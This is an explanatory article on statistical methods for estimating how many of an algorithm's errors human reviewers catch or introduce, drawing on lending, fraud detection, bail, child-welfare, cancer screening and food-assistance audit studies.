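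The basic estimator assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded details, reviewers are no better than chance at picking out the ones who would default. This is a very awkward assumption for human review, because one of the best reasons to employ reviewers is that they may know things the algorithm doesn't. In the example, 20 of the 24 caught errors come from refusing half the people with irregular incomes, which the lender could have done with a simple rule.

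If the reviewers were good judges, perhaps 60 of the 100 people they refused in that group would have defaulted, instead of the 20 that the estimator assumes. The reviewers would then have caught 64 of the algorithm's 120 errors, and the log would be the same. The estimator can also overstate how many errors reviewers catch, because prejudiced reviewers may refuse applicants who are safer than their records suggest.

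Better records would help. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) deals with logs that include information used in past decisions but unavailable to the new policy when it runs. If reviewers wrote down what they learned from phone calls, an analyst could adjust for it even though the algorithm never sees it. But reviewers would also need to do this for the decisions they let stand. A note about a failing employer is useful only if the analyst can find approved applicants whose employers were also failing. And reviewers may never write down some of what they notice, such as a hesitant answer.

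### How wrong the estimate could be

An analyst who can't rule out hidden confounding can still ask how much of it would change the conclusion. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, do this by limiting how far the unseen outcomes can differ from the seen ones. In the lending example, suppose that refused applicants would have defaulted Γ times as often as approved applicants with the same recorded details:

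| Γ | Caught errors | Introduced errors | Net errors prevented | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 156 | −132 | 30% |
| 2 | 48 | 132 | −84 | 46% |
| 3 | 72 | 108 | −36 | 56% |
| 3.75 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 62% |

A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding and gives the basic estimate. With no limit on Γ, the bounds are as wide as possible. The *breakdown value*, the Γ at which the conclusion changes, is 3.75 here. Anyone who thinks these reviewers reduce the number of errors has to believe they can pick out people almost four times as likely to default as others who look the same on paper.

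Rambachan and colleagues used their method to evaluate a credit score, rather than human reviewers, on 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to a loan. With no hidden confounding, the score's area under the curve was 0.637, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Allowing a Γ of up to 1.5 widened this to a range of 0.575 to 0.705. The score's average squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes, and this finding was more robust, since the gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones.

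We can't learn the true value of Γ from the log. Rambachan and colleagues suggest looking for outside evidence, such as whether refused applicants defaulted on a credit card they got elsewhere, or using the chance assignment of cases to different decision-makers.

*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) compares a person using an algorithm with the algorithm alone. It shows that analysts can make the bounds on the difference much too wide by calculating them for each policy separately. Suppose reviewers and the algorithm both refuse another 500 applicants, and nobody knows how many would have repaid. Those refusals add between 0 and 500 errors to each policy. Subtracting one range from the other gives a difference between −500 and 500, but the true difference is zero because both policies refused the same people. Guerdan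 and colleagues avoid this by bounding the difference directly, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did in Dane County.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on about 48,000 synthetic records, based on real patients whom doctors had considered for a care programme with the help of a risk score. With the algorithm alone, a larger share of the patients turned away would have needed the programme. This held for every group except white patients under 65, whereas separate bounds gave a clear answer only for patients aged 65 and over. The result depends on an assumed limit on how strongly the doctors' private information affected enrolment, and the researchers warn against treating it as a conclusive assessment.

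### Letting a few blocked cases through

When the range is too wide to be useful, an institution can collect some of the missing outcomes. Payment companies do this to check their fraud detection. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes how Stripe, an online payments company where he was a manager, deliberately let through a few of the payments that its software would otherwise have blocked.

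In his simplest version, the software scores each payment for risk and blocks those above 50, except for a random 5% that it allows. Each released payment represents 20 blocked ones. Manapat uses invented figures for a million payments:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Allowed | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent among those allowed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
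| Estimated fraud in the whole group | 10,000 | 4,000 × 20 = 80,000 |

The software therefore identifies about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. It also flags about 20,000 legitimate payments.

This is inverse-probability weighting again, but the company set the probabilities itself. There is overlap because every blocked payment had a chance of release. Hidden confounding isn't a problem because a random number generator chose which payments to release, without using any unrecorded information about the customer.

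Stripe refined the method by releasing more payments with scores just above 50, where the software was least certain, and very few with scores near 100. This gets more information out of a fixed budget for fraud losses. The log records each payment's chance of being released, so a payment released with a 1 in 5 chance counts as five. Stripe can also use the same data to test other cut-offs or new models without another experiment. *Hidden Tails* (2026) takes a similar approach to estimating the risk of extreme losses, ranking hidden outcomes by how much uncertainty revealing each one would remove relative to its cost.

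Releasing payments at very low odds can make the estimates unstable. A payment released at odds of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, and Manapat says Stripe's estimates jumped whenever a payment with a very high weight entered or left the 90-day window they covered. Payments also aren't independent, because a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat recommends allowing or blocking the whole session together.

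Stripe was testing software, but a lender could do the same with its reviewers' refusals. If it randomly approved 18 of the 180 people they refused, and six defaulted, each default would count as ten and the estimate would be 60 caught errors. With only 18 loans, the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 100, so the lender would need to run the scheme for much longer to get a precise figure.

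### The child-welfare score fault

A child protection agency can't deliberately show its staff wrong risk scores to test whether they notice, because it can't put a price on the possible harm to children as a lender can on a few bad loans. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault accidentally showed staff wrong scores.

Since August 2016, workers answering the county's child-welfare hotline have had a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. It predicts whether the agency will later place a child outside the home or receive another report about them. Workers decide whether to send someone to investigate. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool marks the report as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the facts the tool used,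 so some of the scores workers saw were wrong.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They studied 11,802 reports, excluding those the law required the agency to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but when a score was too low, workers often investigated anyway. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest.

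Many of these investigations seem to have been justified. In the same range of scores, the agency later offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were also about equally likely to investigate reports that should have been mandatory to investigate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

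The fault didn't produce errors entirely at random, however. In a longer version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova analysed 12,680 reports from before the launch and 10,946 from after it, and could partly predict the scoring errors from case details. Among investigated reports with the same correct score, families whose displayed score was too low had almost three times the odds of receiving services or having an earlier case reopened, so they were evidently at higher risk than even the correct score suggested. The study is good evidence that workers didn't blindly follow the displayed scores, but it can't show how they would have treated the same families if the scores had been right.

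There is much less evidence about scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 57% of reports wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports marked mandatory. The longer study's results suggest that the mark may have led workers to investigate some families unnecessarily, but the study had only 41 wrongly marked reports, too few to be sure.

Neither study can give a capture rate. The agency learns whether a family needs services only if it investigates, so nobody knows how many of the underestimated reports that workers closed were missed errors. In both studies, a score also counts as wrong only if it differs from what the tool should have displayed. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, and workers may find that kind of error much harder to catch. Here they could open the county's records and see the correct information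 that the tool had replaced with zeros. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, and newer staff might rely on it more.

Researchers can answer some questions from the logs without data on outcomes. Fogliato and colleagues worked out which reports the tool alone would have selected for investigation if it had chosen the same number as the workers. It would have selected 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 percentage points. When workers made the decisions, the figures were 62% and 53%, a gap of nine points.

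## The case for comparing reviewers who get similar cases by chance

Old records can't show what a reviewer knew but never wrote down. Economists can work around this when cases reach reviewers by rota. If Monday's loan applications go to a strict officer and Tuesday's to a lenient one, both officers should see a similar mix of applicants, including a similar share whose employers are about to close. Some of the people the strict officer refuses will closely resemble people the lenient officer approves, and the lenient officer's loans show whether such people repay.

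Economists call this a *natural experiment* because the rota in effect assigns cases to reviewers at random, though nobody set it up for research. Like other studies of old records, this approach doesn't require anyone to go without review.

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a simple version of this comparison, called *contraction*. Suppose two bail judges each get 1,000 defendants by rota, with these invented results:

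| | Released | Offended or missed court | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 | 15% |
| Strict judge | 800 | 112 | 14% |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the algorithm's riskiest 100 | 800 | 95 | 11.9% |

The analyst starts with the 900 people the lenient judge released, because the court knows how they behaved. The algorithm ranks them by risk, and the analyst removes the riskiest 100, as if the algorithm had detained them. If 135 of the 900 offended or missed court, and 40 of them were among the 100 removed, the other 95 were among the remaining 800.

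The strict judge also released 800 people, but 112 of them offended or missed court. Compared with the lenient judge, both the strict judge and the algorithm detained 100 more people. The algorithm's choices avoided 40 failures, while the strict judge's avoided only 23.

Contraction can test the algorithm only at release rates below the most lenient judge's, and the result depends heavily on that judge's caseload. It also leaves that judge's 100 detentions in place. An algorithm working alone might have released some of those people, and nobody knows how they would have behaved.

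The best-known early use of this comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which compared bail judges with an algorithm. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) summarises the result as showing that algorithms can outperform some judges at reducing reoffending. But those judges were not reviewing the algorithm's output, so the study provides little evidence about the value of review.

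### Extending the comparison to 62 judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who did review an algorithm's output. They analysed 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge saw a report with the defendant's risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The outcome was *misconduct*, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended.

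The researchers first estimated the average risk of all defendants, including those whom judges detained. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate in that judge's caseload would equal this average. No judge did, but release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, so the researchers extended the trend in misconduct rates across judges to a release rate of 100%. For example, suppose judges who release 80% of defendants see 12% misconduct among those released, and judges who release 90% see 13%. A straight line through these points gives 14% for a judge who releases everyone. With the real data, the estimate was 14.7%. The researchers then repeated this for defendants with scores below various cutoffs. Among those the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8%.

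The second step was to work out how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate. If an algorithm releases everyone below a risk cutoff, its misconduct rate is the average risk of the people it releases, which the first step estimated. The algorithm recommended releasing 84.5% of defendants, so a judge who also released 84.5% should be compared with the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. For stricter or more lenient judges, the researchers moved the cutoff to match the judge's release rate.

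Finally, they subtracted the algorithm's rate from the judge's. If 16% of that judge's released defendants committed misconduct, the judge did 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. Matching the release rates separates skill from strictness, so a judge who is stricter than the algorithm but agrees with it about who is riskiest would have a difference of zero.

### What the overrides did

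On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than a rule that released the same share of defendants at random. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the opposite in Dane County.

The judges released 83% of defendants, so the 2.4-point difference amounts to about 20 extra mistaken releases per 1,000 defendants. When two policies release the same number of people, each extra mistaken release leaves one more harmless person in jail, so there were also about 20 extra needless detentions. By this estimate, review added about 40 errors per 1,000 decisions.

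Both kinds of error rise together, so the judges perform worse no matter how a court weighs needless detention against mistaken release. In Dane County, the result depended on that weighting.

However, the comparison moves the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's release rate, so it does not quite measure what would have happened if every output had stood. On average this makes little difference here, since the judges released 83% of defendants and the algorithm would have released 84.5%. But a judge who released 95% is compared with a much more lenient algorithm than the one the court used.

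The shares of good and bad judges are also less certain than the average. Some judges heard a few hundred cases or fewer, so luck affects their results. The 90% is an estimate of the share after allowing for luck, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. For the share who did worse than chance, the margin is about 28 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The researchers say their estimates are generally too imprecise to tell how well any one judge performs, so a court shouldn't use them to decide whose overrides to restrict.

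The differences between judges seem to be more than luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges predicted from the earlier half to be one point worse than the algorithm were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

### What the better judges did differently

To look for explanations, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. The "low-skill" group contained judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and the "high-skill" group contained everyone else. Although this is a generous definition of high skill, the high-skill judges as a group reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points, while the low-skill group raised it by 3.5 points.

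The better judges did not override the algorithm significantly more or less often than the others, so an institution could not have identified its useful reviewers by their override rates. Experience, political affiliation and legal training didn't predict performance either, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

Both groups treated the facts the algorithm used, such as prior arrests, in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was closely related to risk. They were also more willing to release people whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported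 giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug problems and money.

After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the low-skill judges also became less likely to release unrelated defendants. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the high-skill judges' rate barely changed. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) criticises most research on judges and algorithms for treating a judge's tendency to follow recommendations as a fixed trait. The low-skill judges' response suggests that the criticism is fair, and that a judge's score is an average over better and worse periods.

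Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from their choices about whom to release. They were 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. As in Dane County, if these conditions prevented misconduct, the reduction would be attributed to better choices about whom to release.

### Why the judges need not be equally skilled

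Many studies that use rotas assume that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would release, plus some others. Economists call this *monotonicity*. It implies that all judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in how many they release, so no judge can be better than another at spotting risk. A study of which reviewers are good at their job can hardly make that assumption. In this city, the judge at the 90th percentile had a misconduct rate 6.6 percentage points above that of the judge at the 10th, and judges with similar release rates had quite different results.

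Angelova and colleagues don't need the assumption because skill affects whom a judge releases, and a judge who released everyone would have no choice to make. The best and worst judges would therefore have the same misconduct rate at a release rate of 100%. Below 100%, differences in skill put some judges above the line relating misconduct to release rates and others below it, but this doesn't matter as long as the average relationship, extended to 100%, still gives the correct misconduct rate.

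If lenient judges were also more skilled, their low misconduct rates would pull the line down, making defendants as a whole look too safe and the algorithm too good. The researchers found high-skill judges spread evenly across the range of release rates, which is reassuring. But the line slopes slightly downwards, though not significantly. If judges released the safest people first, it should slope upwards, because more lenient judges would be releasing riskier people.

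### How far to trust the line

Strangely, the downward slope implies that judges on average detained safer people than they released. Misconduct was 15.9% among the people they released, but the line gives a rate of 14.7% for all defendants. Both figures can be true only if about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct.

That is possible, given how some judges reacted to missing telephone numbers, but the finding that most judges did worse than chance depends on it. The margin of error on the 14.7% is about two points, enough to make the difference disappear. Angelova and colleagues also point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate, but by these figures it would have raised the number of people committing misconduct from about 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants.

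The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges detained about 100 whom the algorithm recommended releasing. The study's averages imply that about 9% of those 100 would have committed misconduct, compared with 14% of the low-risk defendants the judges did release. For the average judge to match the algorithm, the rate among the 100 would have to be about 27%, which means the judges would have to be able to pick out low-scoring defendants who were almost twice as risky as the ones they released.

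Chen and colleagues doubt that rotas can generally give exact answers. They call contraction a heuristic and work out what they can prove from chance assignment without it. They can get an exact answer if, for example, how much reviewers disagree about a person is unrelated to that person's risk, among people with the same recorded details. They consider this condition too strong, and it does seem unlikely to hold, since judges probably disagree most about borderline cases. Without such a condition, they can only calculate bounds.

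Angelova and colleagues tried a version that relies less on the line. For each cutoff, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate, then took the best and worst cases for everyone beyond that. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The bounds were tight because, at the lower risk scores, at least one judge generally released everybody. When the researchers ignored the rota and took the best and worst cases for every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

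If every reviewer refuses the same kind of case, overlap fails and a rota doesn't help. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests treating reviewers' consistent decisions as correct where the consistency seems to come from expertise. That may help to train an algorithm, but it can't show whether reviewers are right, because it assumes they are in these cases.

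### Rotas that are not random, and judges with other aims

The method also fails if someone steers cases to particular reviewers, and a rota can give reviewers different kinds of cases even when nobody does. The court in this study ran day and night, with a core group of judges on weekday shifts and others covering nights and weekends, when the police may bring in different kinds of people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared judges who worked the same kind of shift in the same period. Within those groups, the defendants' recorded characteristics were evenly spread across judges. This check can't rule out steering based on something unrecorded, but if a clerk had sent the difficult defendants to a favourite judge, that judge's defendants would probably have had different criminal histories from the others.

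A small office may assign cases to reviewers purely by chance and still have too few reviewers for this comparison, since five reviewers give only five points to fit a line through.

The comparison also assumes that everyone agrees on the decision's purpose. In this city, the law told bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge might still care more about violence than about missed court dates, so the researchers repeated the analysis for each type of misconduct separately, and again with each offence weighted by its estimated cost to society. On the weighted measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The less accurate judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, because the judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to have smaller racial gaps in release.

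Other reviewers have several legitimate aims. A judge passing sentence may consider punishment as well as the risk of reoffending, and a college admissions officer may want a varied class as well as high grades. If an algorithm predicts only one of these things, a reviewer who overrides it for the sake of another will look unskilled, even if every override was right.

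## Can errors be counted in cases nobody verified?

Most studies of human review check the cases where the reviewer and the algorithm disagreed, but few check the cases where they agreed. In the invented example, checking only disagreements means verifying the 300 overrides but not the 9,700 outputs that reviewers accepted. The institution then can't count the 120 errors that reviewers missed, so it can't calculate its capture rate.

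Despite this gap, researchers can use parallel readings to compare two ways of working, because errors common to both cancel out. But a regulator can't use them to find out how many wrong decisions still get through.

### Partial verification in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. A biopsy can show whether a man has prostate cancer, but doctors usually recommend one only after a high result on a blood test. Few men with low results have a biopsy, so most cancers the blood test missed stay hidden. This is *partial verification*, which means checking the true answer for only some cases, chosen in a way related to the result being judged.

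Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

| | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, assumes that among people with the same scan result, the unverified had cancer at the same rate as the verified. That gives about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the estimated sensitivity falls to 57%. The correction also raises the estimated share of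 healthy people with a normal scan from 58% to 91%.

Researchers often overlook this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. It also occurs when the "test" is a person's judgement. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation* criticises two studies of how well police officers recognise people on drugs, because the researchers ordered laboratory tests only for people the officers had judged impaired.

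### Correcting the capture rate

We can apply the correction to human review by treating an override as a positive test and an error by the algorithm as the disease. Sensitivity is then the capture rate.

Suppose the institution verifies all 300 overrides and also asks experts to check a random 5% of the outputs that reviewers let stand:

| | Cases | Verified | Algorithm's errors found | Estimated total |
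|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrode | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Reviewer let it stand | 9,700 | 485 | 6 | 120 |

Simply pooling the verified cases gives a capture rate of 200 / 206, or 97%. But each of the six missed errors represents 20, because the experts checked one case in 20. The corrected rate is

*c* / (*c* + *m* / *f*) = 200 / (200 + 6 / 0.05) = 62.5%,

where *c* is the number of caught errors, *m* is the number of missed errors in the sample and *f* is the share of accepted outputs that the experts checked. This is the same weighting that analysts use on logged decisions, except that the weights come from each case's chance of being checked.

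The uncorrected figures also greatly overstate how often reviewers override right outputs. Reviewers changed 100 of the 579 right outputs (17%) among the verified cases, but about 1% of right outputs among all cases.

The corrected capture rate is still very uncertain because it depends on only six missed errors. Six errors in a sample of 485 are compatible with about 44 to 261 missed errors in all 9,700 cases, so the capture rate could be anywhere from 43% to 82%. If the experts checked 20% of the accepted outputs and found 24 errors, the range would narrow to about 53% to 72%.

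A sample with no errors is especially misleading because the formula then gives a capture rate of 100%. Even if all 485 outputs were right, reviewers could have missed about 70 errors in the other cases. Cronin and Vickers found this mistake in a published study of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case among the verified patients would have reduced that to 70%.

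Verifying more cases helps only if it turns up more missed errors. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test, mostly people with high screening results. The corrected estimate of the screening test's accuracy was about as precise as one from a study of only 100 people, all of them verified. By contrast, a real study of heart scans found 32 missed cases, and if it had found 25, its corrected sensitivity would have risen only from 65% to 68%.

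### When the checks are not random

The correction assumes that among cases with the same review result, the chance of verification doesn't depend on whether the algorithm was wrong. Statisticians call this *missing at random*. Choosing which cases to verify by lottery ensures it, but many institutions learn about missed errors from complaints, which people are more likely to make when a decision is wrong.

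Suppose 10% of the people affected by a missed error complain, and 1% of those whose decision was right also complain. The institution investigates about 108 complaints and finds 12 missed errors. Counting only those 12 gives a capture rate of 94%, although the true rate is still 62.5%. Applying the correction is no better, because it treats the complaints as a random sample and estimates about 1,080 missed errors, for a capture rate of 16%.

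If an institution recorded why it checked some cases more often than others, it can correct for the uneven checking. For example, auditors who check large claims more often can estimate missed errors separately for large and small claims. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* applies a similar correction to people who have taken three screening tests, when the combination of results determines who gets the definitive test.

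An auditor's unrecorded hunch is harder to correct for. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, propose new corrections, but these also require the missing-at-random assumption. Some of the 48 correction methods that *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* lists allow verification to depend on whether the output was wrong, but they need another assumption instead, such as a guess at how much more likely a wrong output is to be checked.

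When a decision determines which outcomes can be observed, a problem called selective labels, the error rate in verified cases usually can't be applied to the rest. In Dane County, the error rate among people released on a signature bond doesn't show how many others got cash bail needlessly. A random audit wouldn't help, because no auditor can look up what someone given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Audits work better for questions such as whether a family qualified for a benefit, because the answer doesn't depend on what the agency decided.

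### When the checks use different standards

An institution can verify every case and still get the wrong capture rate if it checks overrides one way and accepted outputs another, which is called *differential verification*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had an angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels that served as the definitive test. The researchers counted the other 74 as free of clots if follow-up showed no evidence of any. A small clot that dissolved on its own might show up on an angiogram but not in the follow-up.

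Institutions may want to do the same by sending overrides to an expert panel and giving accepted outputs a quick look. If the quick look finds only three of the six errors in the sample of 485, the capture rate will appear to be 77%. If it finds all six but also marks 1% of the correct outputs as wrong, the count will be about 11 errors, and the capture rate will appear to be 48%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that this bias can raise or lower an estimate.

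Asking experts to settle only the disagreements is an extreme version, because the institution then treats agreement as proof that the output was right. Laboratory scientists do something similar, called discrepant testing, when they compare two tests and retest only the samples on which the results differ. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* cites this practice as an example of how a study can introduce bias.

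### Estimating what both readings missed

If two people check the same outputs independently, the overlap between the errors they find provides an estimate of how many they both missed. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

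Suppose one reviewer catches 200 of the algorithm's errors and another catches 192, with 120 on both lists. The first reviewer has therefore caught 120 / 192, or 62.5%, of the errors the second one found. If that is also the first reviewer's capture rate for all errors, the algorithm made 200 / 0.625 = 320. More generally,

total errors = (errors *A* found × errors *B* found) / errors both found.

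According to OncoDaily, the AITIC trial's AI strategy found 228 cancers and its standard strategy found 198, with 174 found by both. The formula gives 228 × 198 / 174, or about 259 cancers in total. Together the two strategies found 252, so they would have missed about seven.

That estimate is probably too low. The formula requires the two strategies to be independent, so that a cancer missed by one is no harder than average for the other to find. If some cancers are hard for everyone to find, the two lists will overlap more than they would if the strategies were independent, which lowers the estimate.

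The effect can be large. Suppose each strategy finds 90% of 200 obvious cancers and 10% of 100 faint ones. Each then finds 190 cancers, and 163 appear on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of about four cancers that neither strategy found, but the true number is 83.

There is good evidence that people and AI share blind spots in breast screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from British screening services. The system detected 54.1% of all the cancers but only 25.0% of interval cancers. Similarly, according to Lehnen and colleagues, the Transpara software used in the AITIC trial correctly classifies most cancers found at screening but only about half of interval cancers. Some interval cancers weren't visible on the earlier mammogram, so shared blind spots don't explain the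 whole difference.

Shared training or information can cause the same problem in other kinds of review. Two benefits officers working from the same file will both miss income that the claimant never reported. The formula will instead overestimate the number of missed errors if one reviewer specialises in income errors and the other in housing costs, because their lists will overlap very little.

Interval cancer rates from other screening programmes provide a rough check on the figure of seven. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* reports 208 interval cancers after 129,385 examinations at a Norwegian hospital. That is 1.6 per 1,000, close to the rates in the MASAI trial. At that rate, AITIC's 31,301 women would have had about 50.

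But many interval cancers are not missed errors. If 20 to 30% showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram, as in the studies that Lång and colleagues cite, the figure falls to between 10 and 15. AITIC should also have had fewer interval cancers than an ordinary programme, because it recalled women whom either strategy had flagged. However, interval cancers don't include missed cancers that grow slowly enough for the next screening to find them. Seven therefore seems too low, but we can't tell from these figures by how much. Following the women in Córdoba could give a better estimate, because their interval cancers would include some that both strategies had missed.

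### Two-stage checking in food assistance

The United States runs a large system for finding errors that nobody has flagged in its Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. State caseworkers decide who qualifies and how much they get, so the system mostly checks human decisions, but an agency could check an algorithm's decisions in the same way.

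Each month, states draw a random sample of households that received SNAP benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how state auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information to work out what each household should have received. In fiscal year 2024, a difference of more than $56 between that amount and the amount paid counted as an error.

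GAO's *Improper Payments* reports that states review about 50,000 cases a year and federal regional offices re-review about 25,000 of them. A state that disputes a federal finding can appeal to an arbitrator.

States must also sample refusals and terminations. Under eCFR's *Sampling*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, a large state reviews at least 1,020 paid cases and 680 refused, suspended or terminated ones a year. eCFR's *Federal monitoring* allows federal staff to phone participants or investigate in person when they re-review a paid case, but for a refusal it provides only for checking whether the records justify the state's finding. Verifying the two kinds of case differently, known as differential verification, could leave wrongful refusals undetected.

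Federal officials combine the two stages with a formula from eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance*:

corrected average overpayment = *y* + *b*(*X* − *x*).

Here *y* is the average overpayment that federal staff found in the cases they re-reviewed, *x* is the average the state found in those cases, and *X* is the average the state found in its whole sample. The factor *b* is how much the federal finding rises for each extra dollar the state finds. Suppose *y* is $13, *x* is $10, *X* is $11 and *b* is 1.2. The corrected average is 13 + 1.2 × (11 − 10) = $14.20. If the average benefit is $190, the overpayment rate is 7.5%. Officials do the same for underpayments and add the two rates to get the *payment error rate*. An institution could use this method to combine a quick check of many accepted outputs with a thorough check of a few.

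States can't complete every review, because some households won't cooperate. If a state completes less than 98% of its required sample, officials add 2 × (1 − *C*) × *S* to each of the two rates, where *C* is the share completed and *S* is the rate's standard error. For a state that completes 90%, with a standard error of half a percentage point, this adds only 0.1 points. If the error rate were 7.5% among the completed cases and 15% among the missing households, the true overall rate would be about 0.75 points higher than the rate among the completed cases.

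The system also failed for years because states had a financial reason to report few errors. In 2015, the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General published an investigation of eight states. It found that when state auditors identified an error, they or a committee often looked for a way to reduce it, for example by requesting more payslips in the hope of changing the household's average income. They didn't check cases that looked correct as closely, so the extra checking could remove errors from the count but hardly ever add them. One state sent 53 error cases to its committee, which reduced or eliminated the errors in 16 of them, and the state's reported error rate fell from 3.45% to 2.91%.

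Seven of the states had hired consultants who taught these methods, and those states' reported error rates fell by an average of 55%. The federal agency that runs SNAP objected that the investigation had not documented other possible causes. The inspectors replied that they had found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained the fall.

The federal re-reviews should have exposed the problem, but the inspectors found them inadequate. One weakness is that federal staff work mainly from the household's file and the state auditors' records. If an auditor has used extra payslips to explain an error away, the re-reviewer may accept the explanation.

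USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* says that the department later found data quality problems in 42 of 53 state agencies. USDA published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. In 2018 it reported a rate of 6.3% for fiscal year 2017, up from 3.66% for 2014, and attributed most of the rise to better measurement (USDA, 2018). So the earlier system may have missed more than 40% of the errors by value.

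States will soon have a stronger incentive to hide errors. USDA (2026) reports a national payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, and says that states with rates of 6% or more will have to pay 5 to 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. Wrongful refusals don't count towards this rate, so a state could also lower it by refusing doubtful applications.

To avoid these costs, states are considering having an experienced worker check cases before payment. Chohlas-Wood cites one state where checking income alone took less than five minutes per case. If the state logged the errors these workers corrected, and its auditors sampled the cases the workers passed, it could estimate what share of errors the workers caught. It should separately count the errors that were visible in the file, because a five-minute check of the paperwork can't reveal a job the applicant never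 mentioned.

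## Do reviewers remove more errors than they introduce?

An institution that has counted its caught and introduced errors still has to decide how much harm each kind does. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit may be unable to pay the rent, while a wrong payment costs the agency some money. The value of review is

value = (caught errors × harm of each) − (introduced errors × harm of each) − cost of reviewing.

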